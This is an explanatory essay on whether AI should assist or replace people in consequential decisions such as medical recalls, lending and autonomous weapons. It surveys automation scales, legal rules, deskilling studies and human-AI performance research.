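# Should AI assist or replace people in important decisions, and when does human supervision defeat the purpose?

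## What does it mean for an AI to assist a decision rather than make it?

AI now takes part in decisions that people used to make alone, such as which scans need a doctor's attention, who gets a loan, and which object on a radar screen is a threat. Many ethicists, legislators and companies hold that AI should assist people in such important decisions and never replace them. The usual counterexample is autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Militaries built some of these weapons because a person would be too slow, so requiring a person to judge every shot would leave those weapons with little purpose. Whether the counterexample works depends a good deal on what "assist", "replace" and "supervise" mean, and people on both sides use them loosely.

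### One decision, made four ways

A hospital must decide whether to call back a patient who has gone home after a head scan. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe software that could inform this decision. It analyses head CT scans for fresh bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. A missed bleed can kill the patient, while an unnecessary recall means a journey, some worry and perhaps an unneeded procedure.

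The hospital could let the software only provide information, marking the regions and showing the score, while a radiologist reads the scan and decides. It could let the software recommend "recall" or "do not recall", which the radiologist accepts or rejects. It could let the software act unless stopped, booking a recall that goes out after an hour if no radiologist cancels it. Or it could let the software act alone, recalling some patients and clearing others without anyone reviewing the individual cases.

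Software assists a decision when it informs or recommends and a person decides. It replaces the person when its output takes effect without anyone deciding the individual case. Software that acts unless stopped can do either. If a radiologist opens the scan and lets the booking stand, the radiologist has decided. If the hour runs out while the radiologist is busy elsewhere, nobody has decided, and the software has replaced the doctor for that patient, even if the hospital's policy calls it assistive.

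Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) similarly sorts robotic weapons by whether a human is in, on or out of the loop. With a human in the loop, the weapon selects targets and fires only on a person's command. With a human on the loop, it does both under the oversight of an operator who can override it. With a human out of the loop, it needs no human input. The last two categories can be hard to separate. Human Rights Watch counted a weapon as fully autonomous if it had an operator on the loop whose supervision was too limited to matter. As Human Rights Watch (2013) noted, the US Defense Department's 2012 directive uses "autonomous weapon system" for weapons with or without a human supervisor.

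Decades earlier, the engineers Sheridan and Verplank (1978) had drawn finer distinctions in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of how people steer underwater vehicles from a distance when the vehicle's own computer does part of the work. Researchers still use their ten-level scale of automation. At level 1 the computer gives no help. It offers all the options at level 2, a few at level 3 and one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a set time. From level 7 upwards the computer acts first, and the levels differ only in what the person learns afterwards: everything (7), whatever the person asks about (8), whatever the program selects (9), or nothing (10).

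If the person does nothing, a level 5 machine waits for approval, while a level 6 machine acts. Level 5 is not always safer. A radiologist who falls behind on approving recalls leaves a bleeding patient at home, which is plainly worse than the needless recalls that go through when she falls behind on vetoes. With a gun, firing without approval may well do more harm than failing to fire.

A single scale also has trouble with software that only informs, since it may do nearly all the work of finding a bleed but leave the doctor to decide whether to recall the patient. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) dealt with this by splitting a task into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, carrying it out) and letting the level of automation differ at each. They also warned that automation changes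 what people do as well as taking over part of it. Even assistive software can have this effect, because a doctor who sees only the regions it highlights is making a different decision from one who searches the whole image.

*Guideline for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018) adapts this line of research to weapons, using five levels that closely match the hospital's four options.

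| The AI's part | Role | Human's place | Ten-level scale, for the choice of action | Sharkey's level for weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives information | Assistive | In the loop | 1 to 3 | 1 or 2: a person deliberates about a target, or chooses from a list |
| Recommends | Assistive | In the loop | 4 or 5 | 3: a person must approve the program's target |
| Acts unless stopped | Replacement, wherever nobody judges the case | On the loop | 6 | 4: a person has limited time to veto |
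| Acts alone | Replacement | Out of the loop | 7 to 10 | 5: the program attacks without human involvement |

### Which decisions count as important

The view that AI should only assist applies to consequential decisions, not to choices such as which film to suggest. Consequential decisions have large stakes, affect people other than the one deciding, and are hard to reverse. These features come in degrees, and a decision can have some without the others. A single decision can also be reversible if it goes wrong in one direction and irreversible in the other. The hospital can apologise for a needless recall the same afternoon, but it cannot undo a missed haemorrhage. Shooting at a person has all three features to an extreme degree. Shooting down a rocket destroys an object, though Human Rights Watch pointed out that fragments from a successful interception can still injure civilians.

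A rival approach draws the line by the kind of judgement a decision requires. In *Assistive AI for Augmenting Human Decision-Making*, Gyöngyössy, Török and colleagues (2024) argue for AI as an aid to human judgement, but they accept that a self-driving car may decide for itself when to speed up and slow down, given proper testing and a social consensus on the risks. They are much more reluctant to let AI replace a judge, because a court has to weigh social values and interpret legal norms. Stakes can't explain this difference, since braking at speed is a matter of life and death.

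People who hold the assistive view have to choose whether to require a human decision whenever the stakes are high or only when the decision calls for weighing values. Under the first rule, automatic braking is already an exception, and critics hardly need the example of weapons to challenge the view. Under the second, whether a human must decide to fire depends on the case. Firing at a man carrying a rifle almost certainly calls for weighing values, while firing at a rocket in flight might not.

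### What it takes to supervise every decision

Comprehensive supervision means that a person has the time, information and authority to judge each decision before it takes effect. This is stricter than what Gaube and colleagues call human oversight, which includes watching a system's combined results and stepping in when something looks wrong. A senior radiologist who audits a sample of last month's recalls is overseeing the software but not supervising it comprehensively, since most of the decisions took effect before anyone looked at them.

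A person who must approve an AI's recommendations may still lack the time, information or authority to make the decisions. Suppose the hospital's software recommends which patients to recall, and no recall goes out until a radiologist presses "approve". If several hundred recommendations arrive in one shift, the radiologist is allowed to open any scan but has only a few seconds for each case and no time to open most of them. If there is enough time but the screen shows only the probability score and the patient's number, approving a recall amounts to trusting the score. If the radiologist has both the time and the images, but hospital rules allow only the head of department to depart from a recommendation, the radiologist can see that the software is wrong but cannot overrule it.

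Gaube and colleagues argue more generally that overseers can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise that something is wrong and have enough control to change it. They include time among the things an organisation has to provide. Making people responsible for preventing harm when they lack the agency to prevent it creates an illusion of control.

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who has campaigned against autonomous weapons, makes a similar complaint about military language. In *Losing control of our humanity*, from the Catalan peace institute ICIP, he writes that having a human "in the loop" could mean only that someone presses a button to start an attack, or even that someone programs the weapon before its mission. He also gives an example of an operator who lacks information. The operator judges from the screen that a man firing a rifle is hostile, when a quick look around might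 have shown that the man was shooting at a wolf that was after his goats.

Human Rights Watch cites the military analyst Peter W. Singer on the C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. Singer says its operator has about half a second to override it, and that few operators are willing to challenge what they take to be the machine's better judgement. That reluctance is a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. But even an operator without this bias could not properly check the machine's decision in half a second.

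All of this predates AI. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) observed that automation had been creating more and more jobs in which operators had a great deal of responsibility and very little to do.

The role a policy assigns to an AI system may not match the supervision people actually exercise. InDepthNews' *The Race to Keep War Under Human Control* describes how this could happen with software that officially only advises. The software might rank suspected threats, select objects for attention and estimate the time available to respond, then leave the final decision to an operator who faces hundreds of recommendations. This is an assistive role on paper, but finding out how much the operator really decides requires evidence of how the system is used in practice.

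### "Never", "not yet" and "always responsible"

People who say AI should only assist may be making any of three claims, and often more than one at once.

One view is that AI should never replace people in important decisions. Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch (2013) argued that humans should never delegate life-and-death decisions on the battlefield to machines. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, wants to keep computers from making a much wider range of decisions, from whether a person goes free to whether to launch nuclear weapons.

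Another view is that AI should not replace people yet. In 2011 the US Defense Department said that decisions over the use of force would stay under human control "for the foreseeable future", and Britain's Ministry of Defence said that it "currently" did not intend to develop weapons that operate without human intervention. Human Rights Watch, which quotes both, welcomed the statements but said they allow the policy to change. Gyöngyössy and colleagues add a similar qualification about judges, finding that replacing them is less supported "at least in the current structure of our societies".

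The remaining claim is that a person must always be responsible. The World Economic Forum's *Algorithmic warfare is coming. Humans must retain control* (2018), by a contributor from the International Committee of the Red Cross, argues that humans must remain responsible for decisions to kill, injure and destroy. Christian Enemark, a professor of international relations, told the House of Lords that a human agent should always make the decisions and take responsibility for them, according to Computer Weekly's *AI can never be given control over combat decisions Lords told*. These are two separate claims, and it is possible to accept the second and reject the first. For example, a hospital can let software recall patients on its own and still take responsibility for every patient the software misses.

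Different evidence counts against each claim. A single case in which replacement is right, whether actual or foreseeable, is enough to refute "never". "Not yet" is harder to refute because people usually hold it about one kind of decision at a time. Proof that a machine may now shoot down rockets unaided would refute "not yet" for rockets, but not for sentencing or attacks on people. Only a case where a machine rightly decides and no person can fairly answer for the result would disprove "always responsible". A justified replacement need not be such a case, since people still chose to install the system and switch it on.

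The responsibility claim requires that a person can fairly be held responsible, because otherwise naming someone to take the blame would satisfy it. A commentary from the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics predicts that robots will in effect make some lethal decisions even where the official rules leave those decisions to people, and that soldiers will then have to bear responsibility for actions that are not their own.

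Reasons can also fall short of the claim they are meant to support. Error rates alone, for example, can justify keeping a decision from machines until they improve, but not forever. *Losing Humanity* calls for a permanent ban on fully autonomous weapons, partly on the grounds that a robot could not read human intentions well enough to tell a frightened civilian from an attacker. If that forecast about technology turned out wrong, the ban would have to rest on the report's other grounds, such as the difficulty of holding anyone to account.

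### The counterexample as an argument

The counterexample to the claim that AI should never replace people in consequential decisions has five premises. (1) Some decisions to use force are consequential. (2) In some of these, either the decision window (the time between when a decision becomes possible and when it is too late) is too short for a person to judge the case, or the weapon has to act where no person can reach it. (3) If a person must judge every such case, the weapon fires too late or not at all, and its intended benefit is lost. (4) No assistive arrangement, such as earlier warning, more operators or a better display, would recover that benefit. (5) The benefit is large enough, and the machine's mistakes are rare and limited enough, to make it permissible for the weapon to act without a person deciding the individual case. Therefore, (6) AI may rightly replace people in some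 consequential decisions.

Premise 2 is the easiest to support. People cannot react fast enough to protect a vehicle from an anti-tank rocket, according to the World Economic Forum's *The trouble with trying to ban 'killer robots'* (2017), which counted more than 30 nations using human-supervised autonomous weapons to defend ships, vehicles and bases. This wide use is also some evidence for premises 3 and 4, since few armed forces would give up control without some benefit. It does not establish premise 5, which is a moral claim, because a critic can accept that people react too slowly and still deny that the weapons' speed makes using them permissible.

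Other arguments for autonomous weapons do not rely on these premises. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) cites Shin-Shin Hua of the University of Cambridge, who considers such weapons strong candidates to replace human operators because they can base decisions on large amounts of data. This argument concerns the quality of decisions, so it would apply even if a person had plenty of time to decide. The same article cites Tim McFarland of the University of Queensland, who finds no rule of international humanitarian law that necessarily rules out a degree of reliance on machines. If he is right, there is no blanket legal objection to premise 5, but the moral part of the premise remains unsettled.

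A rocket interceptor may not count as AI. Sharkey distinguishes automatic machines, which run through a programmed sequence in a structured setting, from autonomous ones, which use sensors to adjust to an open setting, and Human Rights Watch places existing missile defences nearer the automatic end. The example still counts against "never", because it would be strange to let a simple program fire unaided but forbid one that distinguishes targets better for being AI. The distinction does bear on premise 5. A machine that responds only to fast objects on a collision course has few ways to go wrong, so permission for it may not carry over to one that has to tell a soldier from a farmer.

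## Why should people keep important decisions for themselves?

Suppose the hospital's recall software, acting alone, misses fewer bleeds than the radiologists do. Many people would still want a doctor to decide, but they would need a reason that holds even when the software performs better. The most familiar reason, that a person catches the machine's mistakes, holds only if checking improves the results. Objections about dignity and responsibility may also hold, but they are strongest where machines kill. Four other reasons apply to consequential decisions in general. People can claim an explanation and an appeal when a decision goes against them. Public power has to be legitimate. People who stop deciding may lose the ability to decide well. It should also be possible to undo mistakes and take back power.

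### Explanation and appeal

A bank refuses a woman a mortgage because software gave her a low score. If the score is based on someone else's unpaid bill, she can't find that out unless the bank explains the score. The explanation does her little good unless she can point out the mistake to someone who can change the decision.

Legal scholars have turned this claim into specific rights. The philosopher John Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) describes a proposal by Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz that would give people the right to learn that an algorithm had singled them out, see the evidence and logic it applied, and appeal to an impartial adjudicator such as a court. Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale wanted regulators to oversee credit-scoring algorithms and the public to see how those algorithms work. They found no credible evidence for the objection that applicants who know the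 formula will game it.

In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) says that research on human oversight usually concentrates on the person using the software, such as a judge or doctor. Ji thinks it matters at least as much whether the person affected by the decision can understand, question and reshape it. Some computer scientists work on a version of this called recourse. Their methods tell a credit applicant, for example, what she would have to change to get a different answer, such as paying off one of her cards. The better methods suggest only changes she can make. Ji objects that recourse takes the bank's measure of creditworthiness for granted. The applicant learns how to meet it but gets no say in whether it is a good measure.

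None of this obviously requires a person to make the first decision. A bank that lets software decide on loans can still give reasons for a refusal and let applicants appeal to someone with the authority to overturn it. A loan officer can refuse someone on a hunch and never explain why. When staff time is limited, applicants may be better off if staff spend it on disputed refusals rather than routine approvals.

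Many people never appeal, which is a serious weakness of relying on appeals. Alvarez-Pallete, Calderón and colleagues argue in *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) that people often hold data rights they lack the understanding or leverage to use. Investigating a complaint can also require technical expertise and system access that many public bodies struggle to maintain. Ji adds that disadvantaged people are the least able to absorb the harm when a system gives them bad guidance. But having a human make the first decision would not help these people much either if that person simply follows the system's score.

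### The legitimacy of rule by algorithm

Danaher's argument is about the state. Courts, tax offices and police forces coerce people, which they have a right to do only if their procedures are legitimate. Some theorists think that good results make a procedure legitimate, while others look only at how the procedure treats people. Danaher thinks both matter, because cruelty to witnesses would be wrong even if it made verdicts more accurate, and a respectful process would be unacceptable if it clearly led to bad decisions.

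Danaher uses "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit how people can take part in them. People can still make the final decision in such a system. In one of his examples, software constantly sorts through financial records and issues recommendations or even court summonses, and tax officials choose whether to follow them. Danaher argues that legitimate procedures must allow people to participate in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms limits both. He models this on David Estlund's argument about rule by experts, that knowing better does not by itself entitle anyone to rule because people subject to power are entitled to reasons they can follow.

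Danaher thinks citizens need to know more than that the software looks for likely tax evaders. They must be able to examine the factors it uses, though they don't have to understand every line of code. He sees several obstacles to this: companies and government agencies keep their algorithms secret, programmers often cannot explain the outputs of machine-learning systems, and each algorithm works together with many others. He compares the result to an Amazon warehouse where software puts each item wherever there is space. The workers know the purpose of the arrangement, but they can't find anything without the software.

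Danaher also gives reasons not to simply refuse such systems. Tax evasion takes money from public services, and understaffed agencies miss patterns that algorithms can find. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky argues that automation can make procedures fairer, because it limits the discretion of officials with unconscious biases. He suspects that some of the unease about automated profiling comes from a privileged majority that benefits from those biases. Danaher is more cautious, since programmers can build the same biases into software, but he accepts that a government has to weigh the loss of understanding against better results and possibly fairer treatment.

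Danaher doubts that human review solves the problem. A reviewer cannot assess reasoning that no human can follow. If a few specialists can follow it, courts and citizens defer to them, which brings back rule by experts. He considers other remedies, including drugs or implants to improve people's thinking, and personal AI assistants to help them understand the official systems. He finds none of them sufficient alone.

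If Danaher is right about review, an official who approves a summons without knowing why the software chose that taxpayer adds almost nothing to the summons's legitimacy. A penalty for late tax returns that a machine applies under a published rule might be more legitimate, because anyone can read the rule, check the result and campaign to change the rule. So the argument is more about which systems a state may use, and who controls them, than about whether an official approves each output.

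Private companies also exercise this kind of power. Alvarez-Pallete and colleagues describe platforms that set rules for speech and visibility through their own terms and opaque software, where a democracy would use public procedures that people can contest. Danaher's argument doesn't automatically apply to companies, since customers can sometimes leave, but it becomes stronger as the services become harder to live without.

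### Losing the skill to decide

People may also get worse at decisions they no longer make. The philosopher Shannon Vallor (2013) applied this worry to moral judgement in the armed forces in *The Future of Military Virtue*. Brian Patrick Green, in *Artificial intelligence decision making and moral deskilling*, defines moral deskilling as losing skill at moral decisions through lack of experience and practice. The idea draws on the sociologist Harry Braverman's account of how machines and new management methods made workers' crafts redundant.

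Vallor argues that people learn moral skill from good examples and repeated practice in real situations. Soldiers cannot acquire courage or discipline in a classroom or a simulator, she says, so if machines do more of the fighting, the people who supervise them will have less moral skill. She considers this a significant risk even if the armed forces keep a human on the loop. Her argument poses a difficulty for anyone who proposes supervision as the remedy, because an operator who watches a machine and rarely steps in gets little practice.

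In *Tools of war and virtue*, Hovd (2023) replies that Vallor treats military virtue as entirely separate from ordinary virtue. If courage in war is a form of ordinary courage, a decent person already has much of what a soldier needs and has to learn how to apply it. Hovd points out that if only war could teach the relevant judgement, elected civilians would be unqualified to oversee an army, and most soldiers would not have seen enough of war to learn it either.

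Vallor and Hovd both discuss Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot who landed between advancing US troops and fleeing villagers during the My Lai massacre in 1968. Vallor treats him as a model of military virtue, while Hovd traces his conduct partly to a family that denounced racism, to the Boy Scouts and to his church. One man's biography can't show how much each of these contributed. Hovd still accepts that technology can cause ethical deskilling, but thinks it is more likely to do so by changing what military institutions can do than by stunting individuals' character.

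The evidence is better for a perceptual skill, spotting adenomas during a colonoscopy. Adenomas are growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. Four Polish centres introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

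The centres found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations on days with the software switched on. This was more than on days without it but less than before they had the software, though the difference from before could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that trials comparing assisted and unassisted examinations overstate the benefit of AI, because doctors who are used to it may do worse when they work alone.

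The comparison between the two periods wasn't randomised, so other changes could explain the fall in detection. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second. Detection fell most at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, so part of the fall might be a return to normal after an unusually good spell. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so the fall doesn't show that doctors missed more of the most worrying growths. A later review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, treats the result as an early signal.

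Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, looked for a lasting loss of skill and didn't find one. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before using AI, while using it, and after they stopped. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

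| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise among inexperienced doctors while they used AI was statistically significant. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a 95% interval from 0.76 to 1.12. That interval includes a small lasting loss but excludes one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, although the two studies measured different things. The result for inexperienced doctors is weaker evidence because three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and the group was gaining experience throughout, which could have hidden a loss.

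Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline could fade once doctors stop using the software.

In both countries the AI assisted by marking spots, and the doctor decided. If the Polish decline is real, it happened under the arrangement that the assistive view recommends, despite regular days without AI. This might matter little to a hospital that always has working software, but the assistive view relies on doctors who can tell when the software has missed something. An assistant that weakens this ability undermines the case for leaving the decision to the doctor. It is unclear whether moral judgement fades in the same way, since deciding whom to shoot is very different from spotting a polyp.

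### Keeping mistakes and power reversible

Software that misreads scans can harm patients at every hospital that uses it before anyone compares the results, while a radiologist who makes the same mistake harms only her own patients. Leaving decisions to many people limits how far one mistake can spread. It also keeps staff available who can take over if a hospital has to switch the software off.

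Replacing people could also remove a check on power. A government that wants to do something terrible usually needs many people to carry it out, and some of them may refuse or intervene, as Thompson did at My Lai. Software doesn't refuse unless someone has built it to. Human participation is an unreliable safeguard, however, since people also carried out the massacre.

Dependence on a system can become hard to undo. Danaher warns that it may be very difficult to insist on explainable algorithms once opaque ones have taken over a field. Alvarez-Pallete and colleagues describe how companies with more users collect more data, which improves their products and attracts still more users. Ji is concerned with individuals. A student who drops a subject because software rates her chances as poor may never find out how she would have done, and the precise-looking number makes the prediction seem more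 certain than it could have been. Ji thinks that when AI guidance fails, institutions should acknowledge that people have lost options and repair the loss.

Yet having a person make a decision doesn't make it easier to reverse. A surgical cut is permanent whether a surgeon or a robot makes it. Errors in software can be faster to correct, since a hospital may be able to fix a faulty threshold in a day and use its records to find every patient affected, while retraining a department of radiologists takes much longer. Decisions are easier to reverse when the hospital keeps good records, waits before taking drastic steps, can switch the system off and has staff who can manage without it. It can do all of this without involving a doctor in every decision.

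Some acts cannot be undone however good the records are, so any check has to happen before the act. Having a person make the decision is valuable in these cases if that person has time to judge the case and judges it well. But waiting can also cause irreversible harm, as it does when a patient has an untreated bleed.

### How European law has adopted the view

European law has had a version of the assistive view since 1995. Article 15 of that year's Data Protection Directive, which Danaher quotes, gave people the right not to be subject to certain significant decisions "based solely on automated processing" of data about things like their creditworthiness or performance at work.

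Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive in 2018, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. So a bank can sometimes let software refuse a loan, as long as the applicant can then get a person to intervene.

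The word "solely" seems to let a bank avoid the rule by having an employee sign off on whatever the software suggests. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a related problem in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender a poor score for a woman, and the lender then refused her a loan. When she asked how SCHUFA had arrived at the score, it described its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy, and said that its customers made the actual decisions. The court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to offer a contract. Otherwise, the duty to explain the decision would fall only on the lender, which would not know how the score was calculated.

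Under the ruling, a score's legal role depends on how people use it, so a company cannot keep an AI system outside Article 22 merely by calling its output advice. The court did not say exactly how much reliance brings a score under Article 22, so it is unclear whether the article applies when a lender gives the score some weight alongside other evidence.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to build high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively. High-risk AI includes many systems for hiring, credit scoring and policing. Overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. A system can meet these requirements without anyone judging each case beforehand.

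Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate. The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military purposes.

Article 14 does not yet apply. Most of the high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law delayed them, as *The National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now begin on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

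### Which reasons require a person in every decision

The four reasons place different demands on an institution, which can usually meet them without having a person decide each case.

| Reason | What usually satisfies it | When it requires a person beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation and appeal | Usable reasons, and a reviewer who can change the result | The harm comes before anyone could hear an appeal |
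| Legitimacy | Public control of systems that citizens can understand | No rule made in advance can do justice to the case |
| Skill | Regular practice, including work without the AI | Practice on a selection of cases is not enough |
| Reversibility | Records, audits, delays and an off switch | Nobody can undo the act, and waiting is safer than acting |

A disputed mortgage application can usually wait for an appeal, but a family facing eviction may lose its home long before a court agrees that the software was wrong. The right to contest an eviction therefore requires a hearing beforehand. Sentencing needs a judge who can weigh circumstances that lawmakers could not foresee, and a defendant can reasonably demand to address that person.

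The skill argument supports giving people enough decisions to stay competent, but not every decision. The endoscopy studies don't show how many are enough, which could be a tenth of the scans or most of them, depending on how quickly people lose the skill.

Weapons don't fit this scheme well. A person under attack can't contest a human soldier's decision either, so the right to contest gives little reason to prefer the soldier to the machine. Reversibility matters more, because nobody can undo a killing and an attacker can often wait before striking. But if a rocket is already in flight, waiting to intercept it can lead to deaths that are equally irreversible.

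## Does a person who reviews an AI's decisions make them better?

People who review a machine's decisions catch some of its mistakes, but they also overrule it when it was right. A hospital that asks radiologists to check software that decides which patients to recall benefits only if the mistakes they fix outweigh the correct decisions they overturn. Psychologists were comparing experts with mechanical rules decades before anyone had AI to review, and the experts did poorly by comparison.

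### Clinicians and formulas

In 1928 the Illinois parole board published a study of 3,000 offenders by the sociologist Ernest Burgess. Grove and Meehl (1996) describe it in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. Burgess listed 21 facts about each prisoner, such as the crime, the sentence and the number of earlier offences, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists who made their own forecasts did slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left a sizeable share of the cases undecided.

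In his book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl gathered about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of a fixed rule. The experts looked over the evidence and formed a judgement (clinical prediction), while the rule combined the evidence in the same way every time (statistical prediction). The rule did at least as well as the expert in every study Meehl found.

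The pattern held as studies accumulated. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) found that mechanical rules were on average about 10% more accurate than experts at predicting health and behaviour. By Grove and Meehl's count, the rule was clearly more accurate in 64 of the 136 studies, the expert was clearly more accurate in 8, and the other 64 were close to ties. More training or experience made little difference to how well the experts did.

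Meehl himself supplied the best-known argument for letting a person overrule the formula. In his example, a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the professor has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs, so any sensible person would overrule it. Every formula leaves out some rare facts like this, so a person who knows them should be able to improve on it.

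It is hard to tell a fact that justifies overriding a formula from one that only seems to. In most of the 136 studies, the experts had all the information the formula used and more, yet on average they did no better. In a 1943 study, college counsellors predicted students' grades. The formula used only an aptitude score and the student's school record. The counsellors had both, plus a personality inventory, an eight-page form and an interview with the student. They predicted women's grades about as well as the formula did, and men's grades less well. Either the extra material contained few facts that should have changed a prediction, or the counsellors gave weight to too many that shouldn't have.

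Some clinicians objected that statistics describe groups, whereas clinicians deal with individuals. Grove and Meehl reply with the example of a prisoner who must play Russian roulette once and can choose a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers or a revolver with five. He would be foolish to ignore the odds just because he will play only once. They concede, however, that every patient belongs to many groups with different success rates, and that the statistics alone don't settle which group to use.

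People who use both methods still have to choose between them when the predictions conflict, although other clinicians said that using both left nothing to argue about. If an equation predicts that an applicant will do well at dental school and the admissions committee predicts the opposite, the school can't both admit and reject the applicant. A person who reviews an AI's output faces the same choice each time they disagree with it. The early studies mostly compared experts with formulas without showing the experts the formula's answer, so they don't show how well people choose in these disagreements.

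### People and AI deciding together

Later experiments had people and AI work on the same case. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 of these experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well they did together. In over 95% of the systems, the AI had an assistive role, and a person made the final decision after seeing its input.

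The experiments measured performance in different ways, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted the results into 370 effect sizes using Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely participants' scores vary. A g of 0.64 means that people working with AI scored, on average, 0.64 standard deviations higher than people working alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average team would then beat about 74% of people working alone.

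| The combination compared with | Effect size (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Whichever did better alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Whichever did better alone, where that was people | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Whichever did better alone, where that was the AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

So people usually did better with AI's help, but when the AI was better than they were, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone. In one task, spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the combination 69%. In another, identifying birds in photographs, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI.

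Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference, but the kind of task did. People working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone when choosing between set options (g = −0.27), but not when producing something open-ended such as text or images (g = +0.19, which could be chance). Important decisions are usually more like choosing between set options.

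Judging a combination against whichever did better alone is a strict standard. A hospital can't be sure whether its radiologists or its software will do better on next year's patients, so it might reasonably settle for a combination that comes close to the better of the two. But in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro says organisations tend to overestimate the arrangements they already have, and she recommends randomised trials that compare people, AI and the combination.

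The results also varied enormously between experiments. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) note that most of the experiments used simple classifiers that predate today's leading language models. The averages are therefore a better guide to those experiments than to any current system.

Another reason to be careful with the pessimistic result is that people in these experiments rarely had a chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that a typical participant worked through about 30 cases in one sitting, with no practice and without being told which answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included any such feedback.

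Feedback seemed to matter most alongside explanations. When people saw the AI's explanations but never learned the right answers, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When people also learned the right answers, the combination tended to do better (g = +0.30), although the interval runs from −0.18 to +0.48 and the estimate is based on 24 effect sizes. This makes sense, because someone who never learns the outcome can't find out which explanations to believe. But none of the studies assigned feedback at random, so something else about those experiments might explain the difference.

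Learning also doesn't always mean that people contribute more. In three studies with case-by-case data, Berger and colleagues found that people given useful signals learned to side with an AI that was better than they were. Their decisions improved partly because they overrode the AI less often.

### When overrides do more harm than good

Suppose a hospital uses software that makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. A reviewer checks every case, corrects 40% of the errors and wrongly overturns 5% of the correct decisions. Although the reviewer is eight times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one, there are nine times as many right decisions. The reviewer therefore fixes 40 errors and creates 45, leaving the hospital with 105 errors instead of 100.

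In general, let e be the share of cases the AI gets wrong, c the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and w the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Review reduces the number of errors only if

e × c > (1 − e) × w

or, put another way, only if c/w is greater than (1 − e)/e. With c at 40% and w at 5%, the break-even point is an AI that errs in one case in nine, or about 11%. The same reviewer helps a worse AI and harms a better one.

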